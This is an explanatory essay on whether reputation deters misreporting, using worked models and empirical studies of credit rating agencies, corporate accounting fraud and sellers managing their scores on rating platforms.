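In very large panels the benefits under naming, secrecy and counting approach the ratio 1:4:5. Counting beats secrecy only in panels of ten or more experts, and only slightly at ten, so a small committee would do better to publish nothing. Counting also helps people interpret the reports. If 30 of 50 experts have ties that favour approval and 33 recommend it, the evidence probably favours approval. Lukyanov and Salakhov prove that, if the experts behave the same way in both cases, the signed reports and the counts together reveal as much about the drug as the full list of names.

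Counting also gives experts some reward for following the evidence when the truth about the drug never comes out, because their reports serve as a check on one another. In a large panel, the benefit is three quarters of what secrecy provides when the truth does come out. Secrecy and naming provide no benefit at first if the truth never comes out.

The proposal requires conditions that many committees don't meet. The auditor must be able to classify each tie by the conclusion it favours, and must publish the numbers only after the experts file their reports. If the public can look up who has worked for the drug's maker, publishing only the numbers doesn't hide which experts have ties to it. The experts must also expect others to follow the evidence sometimes, even against their ties. If nobody ever does, the public can't judge ability from the reports, and an expert who went against a tie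 would act against their own interest without gaining any reputation.

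## Credit rating agencies paid by the firms they rate

A credit rating agency grades bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and the top grade is usually called AAA. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, issue nearly all ratings in the United States. *Credit Rating Industry* (Jeon and Lovo, 2013) traces the business to 1909, when John Moody began selling ratings of railroad bonds to investors. In the early 1970s the agencies started charging bond issuers instead, partly because photocopiers let investors read ratings without paying. An issuer now pays one fee to learn its likely rating and a second if it wants the agency to publish it. Few issuers will pay to publish a bad rating, so agencies earn more from good ratings than from bad ones.

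### The agencies' defence

After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, critics accused the agencies of being deliberately lax. According to *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009), the agencies replied that laxity would be too dangerous for them because their reputation was at stake. Issuers buy ratings to persuade investors to accept a lower interest rate, so if investors stopped believing an agency's ratings, issuers would stop buying them. *Do Reputational Concerns Lead to Reliable Ratings?* (Mariano, 2008) quotes The Economist's 1996 conclusion that "market forces should make rating agencies careful of their good names".

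The sums make this argument look strong. By Jeon and Lovo's figures, rating a $200 million bond earns an agency up to about $100,000, while Moody's earned $1.78 billion from ratings in 2007, nearly 18,000 times as much. No sensible agency would risk that income for one such fee. Regulators largely agreed. Miele (2013), in *The financial crisis and the credit rating agencies*, writes that the agencies were essentially unregulated before the crisis because most people thought concern for reputation was enough to control the conflict of interest.

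### How much income has to come from elsewhere

Mathis and colleagues tested the defence in a model. In each period, a new firm wants to borrow for a complex project that may be good or bad. Investors would lose money on average if they financed such projects without a rating. A single agency finds out whether the project is good and either gives it a good rating or rejects it. A rejected firm cannot borrow and pays no fee. The agency also earns income from other sources, such as rating ordinary corporate bonds. Investors don't know whether it always tells the truth or is an opportunist that inflates ratings when that is profitable.

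In a numerical example of the model, a project costs 100. Three in ten projects are good and return 110. A bad one returns 110 with a probability of 80% and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 88. An unrated project is worth 94.6 on average, which is less than it costs, so nobody finances it. A good rating from a fully trusted agency raises the value to 110, so the agency can charge up to 10. The agency's discount factor is 0.9.

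Suppose a rating agency earns 10 today by giving a bad project a good rating. The project has a 20% chance of defaulting, and since good projects never default, a default would prove that the agency lied, and investors would abandon it for good. A truthful agency earns an average of 3 per period from complex projects, so if it has no other income, its future earnings are worth 27 today. A 20% chance of losing them is an expected loss of 5.4, which is less than the 10 it gains by lying, so the agency inflates the rating. Income from other products raises the expected loss, as long as the agency would lose that income too.

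| Share of a truthful agency's income from other products | Gain from inflating one rating | Expected loss of future income |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 5.4 |
| 25% | 10 | 7.2 |
| 50% | 10 | 10.8 |
| 75% | 10 | 21.6 |

The agency stays truthful if at least 46% of its income comes from other products. If four projects in ten were good, 28% would be enough, because a truthful agency would also earn more fees from complex projects. Mathis and colleagues prove more generally that reputation disciplines the agency only if a large enough share of its income comes from elsewhere. Comparing one fee with the whole business is misleading because an agency willing to inflate one complex rating is willing to inflate the next one too, so it weighs its reputation against the income from an entire line of business.

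When other income is too small, the opportunist inflates with some probability whatever its reputation, and it always inflates once its reputation is good enough. Suppose the agency in the example has no other income. If investors expected it to tell the truth, they would pay the full 10 for a good rating, and the agency would lie. If they expected an opportunist to approve every project, a good rating would be worth something only when they were at least 64% sure that the agency was the truthful type. When they are less sure than that, the opportunist has to turn down some bad projects to sell any ratings. When they are almost certain that it is truthful, its fee is already close to 10 and another refusal could hardly raise it, so it approves everything.

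Miele describes the "confidence cycles" that follow. When investors are wary, firms issue few bonds and the agency is strict to rebuild trust. As its reputation improves, borrowing becomes cheaper and firms issue more. The agency then becomes lax, a default exposes it, and lending collapses.

### Booms and new products

In the example, the gain and the penalty are the same in every period. *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* (Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, 2010) lets them vary with the economy. The agency in its model chooses how much to pay its analysts, and better-paid analysts spot more of the bad investments. Investors drop the agency as soon as an investment with a good rating defaults. In a boom, fees are higher, other employers bid up good analysts' pay, and few bad investments default, so investors notice fewer mistakes. The agency therefore spends less on accuracy in booms than in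 recessions.

Deliberate inflation follows the same pattern. The agency with half its income from other products stays truthful by a narrow margin, with an expected loss of 10.8 from inflating against a gain of 10. If only 10% of bad projects will default this year and later years are normal, the expected loss falls to 5.4 and the agency inflates. If 30% will default, the loss is 16.2 and it stays truthful. During a boom, an agency that thinks a recession is near has less future income to protect and cuts accuracy further, while one that expects the boom to last has more reason to be careful. Exposure also tends to come late. Defaults on subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit records, began to climb only in 2007, after years of profitable ratings. As in the health agency's case, even a short delay can make misreporting worthwhile.

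Bar-Isaac and Shapiro leave open whether agencies inflate ratings on purpose. An agency with too few good analysts may believe its own ratings, which would make them truthful but poor. Some evidence supports this explanation. Moody's tripled its profits between 2002 and 2006, yet in October 2006 an S&P employee complained in an internal email of a "severe understaffing situation". Banks were meanwhile offering agency analysts million-dollar pay packages.

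New products weaken the penalty for another reason. Hunt (2009), in *Credit Rating Agencies and the "Worldwide Credit Crisis"*, points out that an agency cannot have a valuable reputation for rating something it has never rated before. It has no reputation to lose in the new market, so bad ratings there can hurt it only by damaging its older business. Hunt argues that they mostly would not, since investors can distrust an agency's ratings of mortgage securities and still trust its ratings of corporate bonds. If that is right, the agency's other income does not deter bad ratings, and the expected loss in the table stays at 5.4 in every row. Hunt adds that rational investors may rely on ratings of new products even if they know some are bad, provided the average is good enough.

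### A second audience

In Frenkel's *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation* (2015), both issuers and investors form opinions of a rating agency. An issuer understands its own project, so it can tell immediately whether the agency has inflated the rating, whereas investors have to wait for a default that may never come. The agency can therefore build what Frenkel calls a double reputation, looking strict to investors and accommodating to issuers.

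The agency with half its income from other products is better off by 0.8 if it rates truthfully. If turning down a bad project also meant it lost future business from the same issuer worth just 1 today, it would inflate the rating. The pressure to inflate is greatest when a few large issuers keep coming back, as investment banks did with mortgage securities. Jeon and Lovo conclude from this research that truthful ratings require the agency's reputation for truthfulness among informed issuers not to be too strong, because an agency that issuers know to be strict gains by relaxing its standards.

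### What happened to the ratings

Before 2008, banks bundled mortgages and other loans into pools and sold claims on them in layers called tranches. Losses hit the lowest tranche first, so even a pool of weak loans could support a large top tranche with an AAA rating. According to Jeon and Lovo, about 60% of such structured products worldwide had AAA ratings, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds. Mathis and colleagues found that, other things being equal, the proportion of subprime mortgage securities that the three main agencies rated AAA had risen over the previous eight years. Their model predicts such a rise when complex products become a major source of the agencies' income.

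Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches of structured products during the crisis. Fitch's model had assumed that house prices would keep rising, and a 2% fall was enough to break it.

An agency that sincerely believed house prices would keep rising would also have given a growing share of AAA ratings and then downgraded many of them, so this record doesn't prove misreporting. A study by Griffin and Tang, which Bar-Isaac and Shapiro cite, provides stronger evidence. It found that the agencies mostly adjusted their own models' results upwards, that the adjustments grew substantially between 2003 and 2007, and that securities with larger adjustments were more likely to be downgraded later. Analysts may have good reasons to overrule a model, but securities adjusted for good reasons shouldn't be downgraded more often.

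Concern for reputation sometimes made matters worse, because a source that fears for its reputation has a reason to hide its errors as well as to avoid making them. Mariano (2012), in *Market Power and Reputational Concerns in the Ratings Industry*, quotes a 2008 report by staff of the SEC, the US markets regulator, about a committee at one rating agency. The committee knew that a faulty model had produced the ratings of almost a dozen securities, but it left them unchanged for several months. Its members considered the agency's reputational interest in keeping the error quiet.

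Published ratings could also have been inflated even if every agency was honest. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, analyse issuers who collect several ratings and publish only the best. For a simple bond, the agencies nearly agree, so issuers gain little by shopping around. For a complex one, their honest estimates differ widely, so the highest is probably too high. Jeon and Lovo report some evidence of this from Benmelech and Dlugosz, who found that tranches with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded than those with several. But more than 80% of the tranches had two or three ratings, so shopping probably explains only part of the inflation.

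Investors also had reasons not to complain. According to an analysis published by the Manhattan Institute, the worst rating errors were often predictable, and the blame lies with principal-agent problems among buyers, since the people who chose the securities did not bear the full cost of a bad choice.

### Whether competition helps

Becker and Milbourn found that as Fitch grew from a minor agency into a serious competitor, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings became less informative. They measured competition by Fitch's market share. If reputation worked as the agencies claim, competition should have made them more careful, because investors could turn to a rival. But Fitch's growth also gave an alternative to issuers, who choose which agency rates them.

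Doherty and colleagues found the opposite in another market. A. M. Best had a monopoly on rating insurance companies until S&P entered with stricter standards. An entrant can profit from being strict because strong insurers want a rating that weak ones cannot get. Jeon and Lovo, who report both results, conclude that each view of competition contains some truth. Theoretical models also disagree. In *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010), competition can do harm because issuers shop around for ratings and some investors take ratings at face value. In Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's model with two agencies, each has an extra reason to be accurate, because it becomes a monopolist if the other is caught giving inaccurate ratings.

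### Ratings that regulation makes valuable

The legal scholar Frank Partnoy disputes the agencies' assumption, made in their defence, that issuers would stop buying ratings that nobody believed. Since the 1930s, US rules have used recognised agencies' ratings to restrict what banks, and later insurers, brokers and money market funds, may hold. In his view, an agency sells issuers a licence to reach those investors, which keeps its value even if the rating is uninformative.

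Kisgen and Strahan found evidence for this in the case of Dominion Bond Rating Service, a smaller agency that the SEC recognised in 2003. Recognition changed how Dominion's ratings affected the interest that issuers paid, most of all around the boundary between "investment grade" and "speculative" bonds, where most of the rules apply. Recognition presumably did not make the agency better at judging credit. What happened after the crisis also fits Partnoy's view. The three big agencies kept their dominant position after their reputation had collapsed, whereas in Mathis and colleagues' model investors abandon an exposed agency.

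The same problem has returned with private credit, loans that investment funds and other lenders make outside the public bond markets. Agencies often show their ratings of these loans only to the borrower and the lenders. US insurers have bought many such loans, and they must hold less capital against highly rated ones. Staff of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which US state insurance regulators coordinate, compared about a hundred private ratings with their own assessments and found the private ratings almost three notches higher on average, roughly the distance from A to BBB. The sample is small, and the staff may have been too strict. But inflated ratings would be hard to deter in this market, because the insurers that read the ratings benefit from high ones just as borrowers do, and outsiders cannot compare private ratings with later defaults.

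### Choosing the agency for the issuer

Making issuers pay the same upfront fee whatever the rating would reduce an agency's gain from inflating it. In the example, approving a bad project would then earn the agency nothing extra. But issuers could take their next project to a more generous agency, so the first agency would still want to please them.

Mathis and colleagues therefore recommend a "platform-pays" model, in which issuers deal with a central platform instead of directly with an agency. In Richardson and White's version, described in Macroresilience's *Ratings Reform* (2010), the issuer applies to a platform run by the SEC and pays for the rating, but the SEC picks the agency. Congress took up the idea in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which told the SEC to study a board that would assign agencies to rate new structured products. The SEC reported on the options in 2012, but issuers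 went on choosing their own agencies.

The platform would remove the gain from pleasing an issuer, so it is a stronger remedy than one that only increases the penalty. But Jeon and Lovo note that issuers could still shop for supplementary ratings. An agency sure of its next assignment also has little reason to pay for good analysts, so the board would have to give more work to agencies with better records. The platform's own income must also not grow with the volume of bonds. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin, 2025) shows that a marketplace funded by sales commissions has an incentive to inflate its sellers' reputations.

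The platform also would not stop an agency from misreporting to look competent, as the recession forecaster did. In Mariano's 2012 model, a monopoly agency with unreliable information sometimes gives a bad rating to a project that all the evidence favours, because the project may then fail for lack of money and make the agency look right.

Investors could go back to paying for ratings themselves. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh (2013), in *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?*, find that ratings are less accurate when the issuer orders them than when investors do. But anyone can still pass a rating on to investors who haven't paid for it. Cole and Cooley (2023), in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, conclude that the investor-pays model is efficient only if it overcomes this free-riding, and otherwise produces too few ratings.

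### Making agencies pay

Legal liability adds a direct cost to misreporting, but it is hard to establish because a rating is a forecast, and the agencies have long argued that it is merely an opinion. Proving fraud requires evidence that the agency did not believe its own rating. White (2013) notes in *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies* that the US government sued S&P over its ratings. S&P settled in 2015 for about $1.4 billion, but only some eight years after the market collapsed.

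Hunt proposes a rule that requires no proof of intent. An agency that rates a new kind of product would have to return its profits if that type of product performed badly over time, unless it had disclosed that the ratings were of low quality. Judging a whole product type is far more likely to reveal inflated ratings than judging single bonds. In the example, one inflated rating has a 20% chance of ending in default, so an agency that had to return its fee only after a default would expect to lose 2 of its fee of 10. If it approves 100 projects without regard to quality, about 14 default, compared with none for a truthful agency.

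Repayment alone is not quite enough, because returning the 10 one period later costs the agency only 9 in today's terms, leaving it a gain of 1. Adding interest would close the gap, as would even the smallest reputational loss in the table. A harder problem is that a general fall in house prices can make careful ratings fail along with careless ones, and a rule that punished both would give agencies less reason to be careful. The minimum quality standard would have to allow for such shocks, and agencies would then blame them for failures caused by their own carelessness.

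## Companies that misstate their accounts

A rating agency can defend a bad rating as an honest opinion. Company accounts are easier to check because accounting rules specify how to calculate the figures. A manager who overstates profit therefore faces a direct cost of lying, such as a fine, that grows with the size of the overstatement even if nobody believes it.

### A lie that misleads nobody

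Suppose a company earned $100 million, and its manager knows this but investors do not. The manager gains b for each $1 million of profit that investors believe the company earned, perhaps through a bonus tied to the share price. Overstating profit by $z million costs the manager (c/2)·z², so each further million costs more than the one before. Investors know b and c.

If investors' estimate rises by a million with every extra million in the accounts, that million gains the manager b and adds c·z to the cost. The manager therefore stops at

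**z = b/c.**

With b at $50,000 and c at $5,000, the manager reports $110 million. Investors can do the same calculation, so they subtract $10 million and arrive at the true figure of $100 million. The accounts are false but mislead nobody, and the manager pays $250,000 in lying costs for no gain. But reporting the truth would be worse, because investors would still subtract $10 million and put the profit at $90 million. The manager would save the $250,000 but lose $500,000. Jeremy Stein made a similar argument about company earnings in 1989.

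Doubling c halves the exaggeration to $5 million and the manager's cost to $125,000, so the manager would prefer a stricter regime. But no value of c brings the exaggeration to zero, because the first dollar of exaggeration costs the manager almost nothing. Loss of trust could deter the health agency from every lie because even the smallest lie brought the full loss.

### Reports with a ceiling

Many of the figures that companies publish, unlike profit, have an upper limit. For example, no company can claim to have delivered more than 100% of its orders on time. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) analyses reports with such a limit.

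Suppose that companies' true on-time rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and that each company wants customers to think its rate is 25 points higher than it is. Its loss is the squared gap between customers' estimate and that target, plus k times its squared exaggeration. If k were 0, the reports would be cheap talk, and customers would learn nothing from them because the conflict of interest is so large.

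When k is positive, a company can distinguish itself from slightly worse ones by claiming more than they do. All but the very worst therefore exaggerate, by up to 25/k points, and customers correctly subtract the exaggeration. But claims cannot exceed 100%, so the best companies all report 100%, even when their true rates are lower, and customers cannot tell them apart.

| Lying cost k | True rates that customers can work out exactly | Claim just below the cutoff | Customers' estimate for a company that claims 100% |
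|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | up to 28% | 85% | 64% |
| 1 | up to 66% | 90% | 83% |
| 4 | up to 90% | 97% | 95% |

When k is 1, a company that delivered 60% of its orders on time claims 84%, and customers correctly infer 60%. Companies that delivered 70% and 80% both claim 100%, and customers estimate 83% for both. Customers would underestimate a company that truthfully reported 40%, taking its rate to be 20%. In Kartik's extension of the model, no company gains by staying silent, because the audience can treat silence as a sign of the worst result.

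If the scale had no maximum, every company could exaggerate enough to reveal its true rate. When there is a maximum, a larger penalty for lying shrinks the group of companies that report it but never eliminates that group. A perfect score is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, even if the penalty for lying is large.

### Untrue statements and false beliefs

Companies in Kartik's model are penalized for departing from the truth, but regulators usually punish departures from the accounting rules, which reflect the truth imperfectly. For example, US rules generally make companies treat research spending as an immediate expense, so a company that has just discovered a valuable drug can look unprofitable. Its manager may then inform investors better by breaking the rules than by following them.

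*Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026), which builds on Sobel (2020), separates lying from deception. A lying cost, c, applies to the squared gap between the report and the figure the rules prescribe. A deception cost, e, applies to the squared gap between what investors end up believing and what the manager believes. Fines for misstated accounts are an example of a lying cost. A deception cost might come from damages that depend on investors' losses, or from the manager's wish to keep doing business with them.

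The table gives some results for a case in which the manager knows the company's true value and the rules' errors vary as much as true values do. One unit of value is the standard deviation of true values, and the manager gains 1 for each unit that investors believe the company is worth.

| Lying cost c | Deception cost e | Average exaggeration | Share of the rules' error that gets into the report | Share of investors' initial uncertainty that remains |
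|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.13 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.81 | 28% | 5% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.15 | 72% | 28% |

With no deception cost, the manager reports the prescribed figure plus a fixed exaggeration. A higher lying cost reduces the exaggeration, but investors subtract it either way, so they learn nothing more.

A deception cost gives the manager a reason to correct the rules' errors, which makes the report much more informative. Investors then react more strongly to the report, so the manager gains more from each unit of exaggeration and exaggerates more. A higher lying cost pulls the report back towards the prescribed figure, so the rules' errors return, investors react less strongly, and the manager exaggerates less. A regulator who judges accounts by how far they depart from the rules could therefore conclude that reporting had improved even though investors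 knew less than before.

A very low lying cost combined with some deception cost would make the report almost perfectly informative, but the manager would exaggerate enormously and bear a high cost for it. Bertomeu and Cheynel find that the least costly way to get nearly full information is a very high deception cost with a moderate lying cost. In the example, the manager's expected cost approaches 1 at the best value of c, which is 1, and would be about 2.1 at c = 0.25 or c = 4. Adding a penalty for statements that are both untrue and misleading can bring the manager's cost close to zero, because it lets the regulator reduce the penalty for untruths that mislead nobody. US law already has elements of both approaches. The SEC can punish a material misstatement without showing that any investor relied on it, while damages at trial usually depend on the loss that the misstatement caused.

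Enforcement is harder when only the source can see the standard it should follow, such as an auditor's internal risk score. Bertomeu (2026), in *Private Languages*, shows that tighter compliance with such a standard can make reports reflect more of the standard's errors. If the source's and receiver's interests are close enough, both do better with informal messages that nobody enforces.

Real penalties also have a maximum, because a manager has only so much to lose. Once an exaggeration is large enough to draw the maximum, a larger one adds no further penalty. Bertomeu cites a 2026 paper by Caskey which finds that such a cap can lead all the weakest sources to send the same report. Regulators also tend to overlook small misstatements. *Fraud Power Laws* (Cheynel, Cianciaruso and Zhou, 2023) finds that leaving small frauds undetected can prevent large ones if the punishment for frauds above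 the detection threshold is steep enough, presumably because managers then have a good reason to stay below it.

### What exposure costs a company

If investors always subtracted the right amount, exposing a company would not change its share price. Exposure matters only if investors have misjudged the company, for example because they did not know what its manager stood to gain. In the first example, suppose that half of managers have the bonus, and that investors can't tell which ones and know nothing else about profits. They subtract the average exaggeration of $5 million from every report. They then overestimate by $5 million the profits of companies whose managers exaggerate, and underestimate those of honest companies by the same amount. A higher lying cost now helps investors, since doubling c halves both errors. Bertomeu and Cheynel find a similar benefit when they extend their model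 in this way.

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 companies that US federal authorities pursued for misstated accounts from 1978 to 2002. For each announcement about a case, from the first sign of trouble to the last settlement, they measured the change in the company's share price that day relative to the market. The announcement that set off the investigation cut the price by 25% on average. Over all the announcements, the 384 companies with enough data lost an average of 38% of their value, or $152.5 billion in total.

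Part of that loss only corrected an inflated share price. To estimate this part, Karpoff and colleagues multiplied each company's largest write-off after the violation by the usual ratio of market value to book value in its industry. If a company had overstated its assets by $10 million and similar companies traded at 1.5 times their book value, the estimate would be $15 million. They subtracted this amount, along with fines and legal settlements, from the total loss. They called the remainder lost reputation, meaning the worse terms that customers, suppliers and lenders would offer from then on.

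| Part of the loss | Share of the total | For each $1 of inflated value |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the right price | 24.5% | $1.00 |
| Fines and class-action settlements | 8.8% | $0.36 |
| Lost reputation | 66.6% | $2.71 |

Regulators fined only 47 of the 585 companies, but the reputational loss was more than seven times the legal penalties. That loss is what remains of the total after subtracting the other two estimates, so it includes anything they missed, such as the time managers spent on the investigation or new doubts about the business itself. When Karpoff and colleagues repeated the calculation with a market-to-book ratio 50% higher, the remainder was still more than five times the legal penalties. It was also a larger share of the total loss at companies that spent money on research or had many intangible assets. These companies depend more on promises that contracts can't fully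 cover, which supports the view that the remainder is mostly reputational. Cases serious enough for federal action are probably not typical, however, and a company that quietly corrects its accounts may lose much less.

A US case can produce bad news for years, so its effects are hard to add up. Britain offered a cleaner test, because until about 2011 its regulators announced a case only after finishing it and setting the fine, and investors there hardly ever sued. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) measured how share prices reacted to the 341 cases that the authorities announced between January 2001 and January 2011. Reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines, close to the US result.

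The British losses occurred only when the misconduct had harmed the firm's own customers or investors. When it had harmed outsiders, as money laundering does, the share price did not react. People who trade with a firm change their terms when they learn that it cheats them, but they may not care that it cheats others. Armour, Mayer and Polo conclude in a VoxEU column that fines should be much larger for misconduct against outsiders. They suggest that regulators have begun to accept this, citing the far larger penalties that banks later received over LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate based on banks' own reports of their borrowing costs.

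### How much fraud stays hidden

These losses deter a manager only in proportion to the chance of exposure, which is hard to measure because nobody can count the frauds that stay hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that chance from the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron, the energy company whose false accounts came to light in late 2001. About a fifth of large US public companies used Andersen at the time, and all of them had to find new auditors. The new auditors had every reason to look for problems, and journalists and short sellers were looking too.

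Dyck and colleagues assume that before the scandal Andersen's clients were no more likely to commit fraud than other companies. They consider only frauds that began before the end of November 2001, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred any of them. If such frauds then came to light at 3% of Andersen's former clients and 1% of other companies, the normal probability of detection would be one third if the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud, and lower if it missed some.

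Their best estimate is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. It varies with the kind of misconduct, from 0.29 for frauds that auditors uncovered to 0.52 for cases that led to an SEC accounting release. From these figures they estimate that 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, and that 41% misstate their accounts in ways that go beyond clerical error. Cheynel and colleagues cite earlier estimates that between 10% and 22% of companies misreport each year.

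The result depends on the assumption that Andersen's clients had committed no more fraud than other companies. If they had committed more, the comparison would make detection look less likely than it is. Dyck and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found Andersen's clients no worse than similar companies, and their own estimates hold up after they allow for differences in industry and region. "Fraud" is a loose term here, since companies nearly always settle such claims before a court decides whether they meant to deceive.

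### Who bears the loss

Managers decide whether to misreport, but most of the losses above fall on shareholders. *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) tracked all 2,206 people whom US authorities held responsible in 788 cases between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the proceedings, 93% had lost their jobs, and companies had explicitly fired most of them. Many also paid fines and lost money on their own shares. About 28% faced criminal charges and penalties, and prison sentences averaged 4.3 years.

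That may overstate the deterrent, because it leaves out what the managers gained before they were caught. Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal (2020), in *Does financial reporting misconduct pay off even when discovered?*, compared managers' gains (bonuses, profits from selling shares and the rising value of shares they kept) with their losses (fines, lost earnings and losses on shares) in cases between 2003 and 2016. Even after discovery, 32.9% of the managers gained more than they lost. The share was 8.1% in SEC cases, 27.7% in class actions and 43.5% in cases where a company corrected its accounts and its share price fell sharply.

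In Amiram and colleagues' 2018 draft, only 39% of the managers lost their jobs, and 64% of those found new ones. The gap between 39% and 93% is partly due to who counts as a culprit. Nobody had formally accused the managers in the corrected-accounts group, so some may have done nothing wrong. The draft also leaves out managers under criminal investigation, who had the most to lose. For SEC cases, where the evidence of guilt is strongest, the two studies broadly agree that managers rarely benefit from misreporting if the authorities catch them.

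One such case is the finance chief of OCZ Technology, whom the SEC charged with accounting fraud. According to the draft, this manager lost about $7.6 million, nearly all of it on shares, and gained about $4.6 million, for a net loss of about $3 million.

This illustrative calculation combines figures from different samples. Suppose that false accounts inflate a company's value by $100 million, which helps it raise money on terms worth $20 million to its shareholders. If the fraud is discovered, the company loses $36 million in legal penalties and $271 million in reputation, by the estimates of Karpoff and colleagues. The calculation leaves out the fall back to the correct price because that is not a cost of being caught. It uses the average gain and loss in the 2018 draft for the manager, and assumes a one-in-three chance of detection.

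| | Gain from misreporting | Loss if exposed | Expected loss | Detection probability at which misreporting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders, legal penalties only | $20m | $36m | $12m | 56% |
| Shareholders, including lost reputation | $20m | $307m | $102m | 7% |
| Manager | $10m | $26.7m | $8.9m | 37% |

Legal penalties alone would not make honesty the best policy for shareholders, but the loss of reputation easily does, even if the typical loss is only a quarter as large. The manager's decision is close, because the break-even probability of 37% is within the range that Dyck and colleagues consider plausible. These figures therefore don't show whether the average manager has enough reason to be honest. A chance of prison would give many managers enough reason. But some managers lose much less than the average, and Amiram and colleagues calculate that if the probability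 of detection is 31%, more than half of the managers in their sample would have gained by misreporting.

Damage to a company's reputation is therefore costly enough to deter misreporting, but most of the loss falls on people who don't prepare the accounts. A manager who owns 1% of the company bears about $3 million of the $307 million loss. Other shareholders bear the rest, including some who bought at the inflated price. Those who sold before the fraud came to light keep their profit. Employees also suffer. WorldCom cut 17,000 jobs in June 2002, the month its accounting fraud became public.

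The effect of giving managers more shares depends on when they can sell them. In the simple model, shares that a manager can sell at once raise b, and so increase exaggeration. Shares that the manager must keep for several years add less to b, because the truth may come out before the manager can sell, and they increase the manager's loss if the misreporting is exposed. In the 2018 draft, managers who gained overall held significantly less of their company's stock than those who lost.

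Directors could also do more to stop managers from misreporting if they had more to lose. Under Delaware law, which governs many large US companies, directors can already be held personally liable when illegal conduct exposes shareholders to large legal penalties. Karpoff and colleagues suggest that counting the company's lost reputation as well could increase that liability. Directors' own reputations seem to be a weaker safeguard. Two studies that Karpoff and colleagues cite found little evidence that directors suffer when investors sue their company for fraud, though another found that outside directors lose seats on other boards.

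## Sellers on a rating platform

When a company misstates its accounts, its shareholders bear most of the reputational loss, but someone who sells used phones on an online marketplace bears all of it, provided that the lies affect the record buyers see. That record is usually a score, and buyers who deal with a seller only once have little else to judge by. Arcaklioglu and Eksin ask how a seller should manage its score when only some of its lies are discovered.

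### Why the score overstates honesty

In the model, a seller has some good phones and some bad ones, knows which are which, and lists each as "excellent" or "faulty". It describes the good phones truthfully because it wants to sell them, and nobody buys a phone listed as faulty.

Buyers read the score, a number between 0 and 1, as the share of bad phones that the seller admits to. The platform moves the score a fixed fraction of the way towards 1 after each admission, and the same fraction of the way towards 0 after each caught lie. If the fraction is 5%, a score of 0.80 rises to 0.81 after an admission and falls to 0.76 after a caught lie. Good phones and undetected lies leave the score unchanged.

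Suppose the seller lies about a share u of its bad phones and the detection probability is g. For each bad phone, the score r rises on average in proportion to (1 − u)(1 − r) and falls in proportion to u·g·r. The two balance when the score is

**(1 − u) / ((1 − u) + u·g).**

With u = 0.5 and g = 0.2, the seller admits to 50 of every 100 bad phones and lies about the rest. Buyers catch 10 of those lies and miss the other 40. The score settles at 50/60, or 0.83, although the seller was honest about only half of its bad phones. The proportion of good phones affects how quickly the score reaches 0.83 but doesn't change that final value.

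Occasional lies barely lower the seller's score. If the seller lies about one bad phone in twenty, its score is 0.99, as if it had lied about only one in a hundred. The absolute gap between score and true honesty is widest when the seller lies about 69% of its bad phones. Its score is then 0.69, but its true honesty is 0.31.

### What the seller gains

Suppose 30% of the phones are good. Buyers differ in how much a bad phone would hurt them, and in the paper's main example the share who buy a phone described as "excellent" equals the probability they assign to it being good. The table compares buyers who take the score at face value with buyers who know the detection probability and correct for lies that go undetected.

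| Share of bad phones listed as "excellent" | Score | Sales per 100 phones, buyers who take the score at face value | Sales per 100 phones, buyers who correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 30 | 30 |
| 25% | 0.94 | 41 | 30 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 47 | 30 |
| 75% | 0.63 | 44 | 30 |
| 100% | 0 | 30 | 30 |

In the middle row, the seller lists 65 phones as excellent. Buyers who trust the score expect 72% of these to be good and buy 47. In fact only 46% are good, and buyers who know this buy 30. When buyers know the true share, extra lies add "excellent" listings but reduce buyers' trust in exact proportion, so sales don't rise.

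The tie in the last column depends on how cautious buyers are. Against buyers who correct the score, the seller does best by always telling the truth if the typical buyer loses more from a bad phone than they gain from a good one. If the buyer loses less, the seller does best by always lying. Against buyers who take the score at face value, honesty is best for the seller only if the loss from a bad phone is at least 1/g times the gain from a good one, or five times when g is 0.2.

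Better detection reduces the seller's profit from managing its score faster than it reduces lying. If buyers caught four in five lies, the seller would still do best by lying about 38% of its bad phones, but it would sell only about 7% more than an honest seller.

### Building up trust and spending it

Arcaklioglu and Eksin prove that if the score moves slowly, holding it at the best level sells at least as much as repeatedly building a high score with honest listings and then exploiting it. Each score has a steady sales rate, which is the rate the seller can sustain while keeping the score there. Selling faster lowers the score, and the seller loses the extra sales while raising it again. Over a full cycle, the seller therefore averages the steady rates of the scores along the way. With g = 0.2, those rates are between 40 and 47 sales per 100 phones for scores between 0.60 and 0.95, so a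 seller whose score swings across that range can't beat one who stays at the best score, about 0.80, and sells 47 throughout. The seller can stay there by being honest whenever the score is below 0.80 and lying whenever it is above.

Cycles of building and exploiting trust can raise a seller's sales when demand is seasonal. In a simulation where demand swung 50% above and below its average every 200 periods, building trust before the peak and exploiting it during the peak raised sales by 5.4%. The gain was 1.3% for seasons of 400 periods and negligible for seasons of 1,000. Wide swings in trust can also be profitable if switching between honesty and lying is costly, though a seller who lies at random at a constant rate never has to switch.

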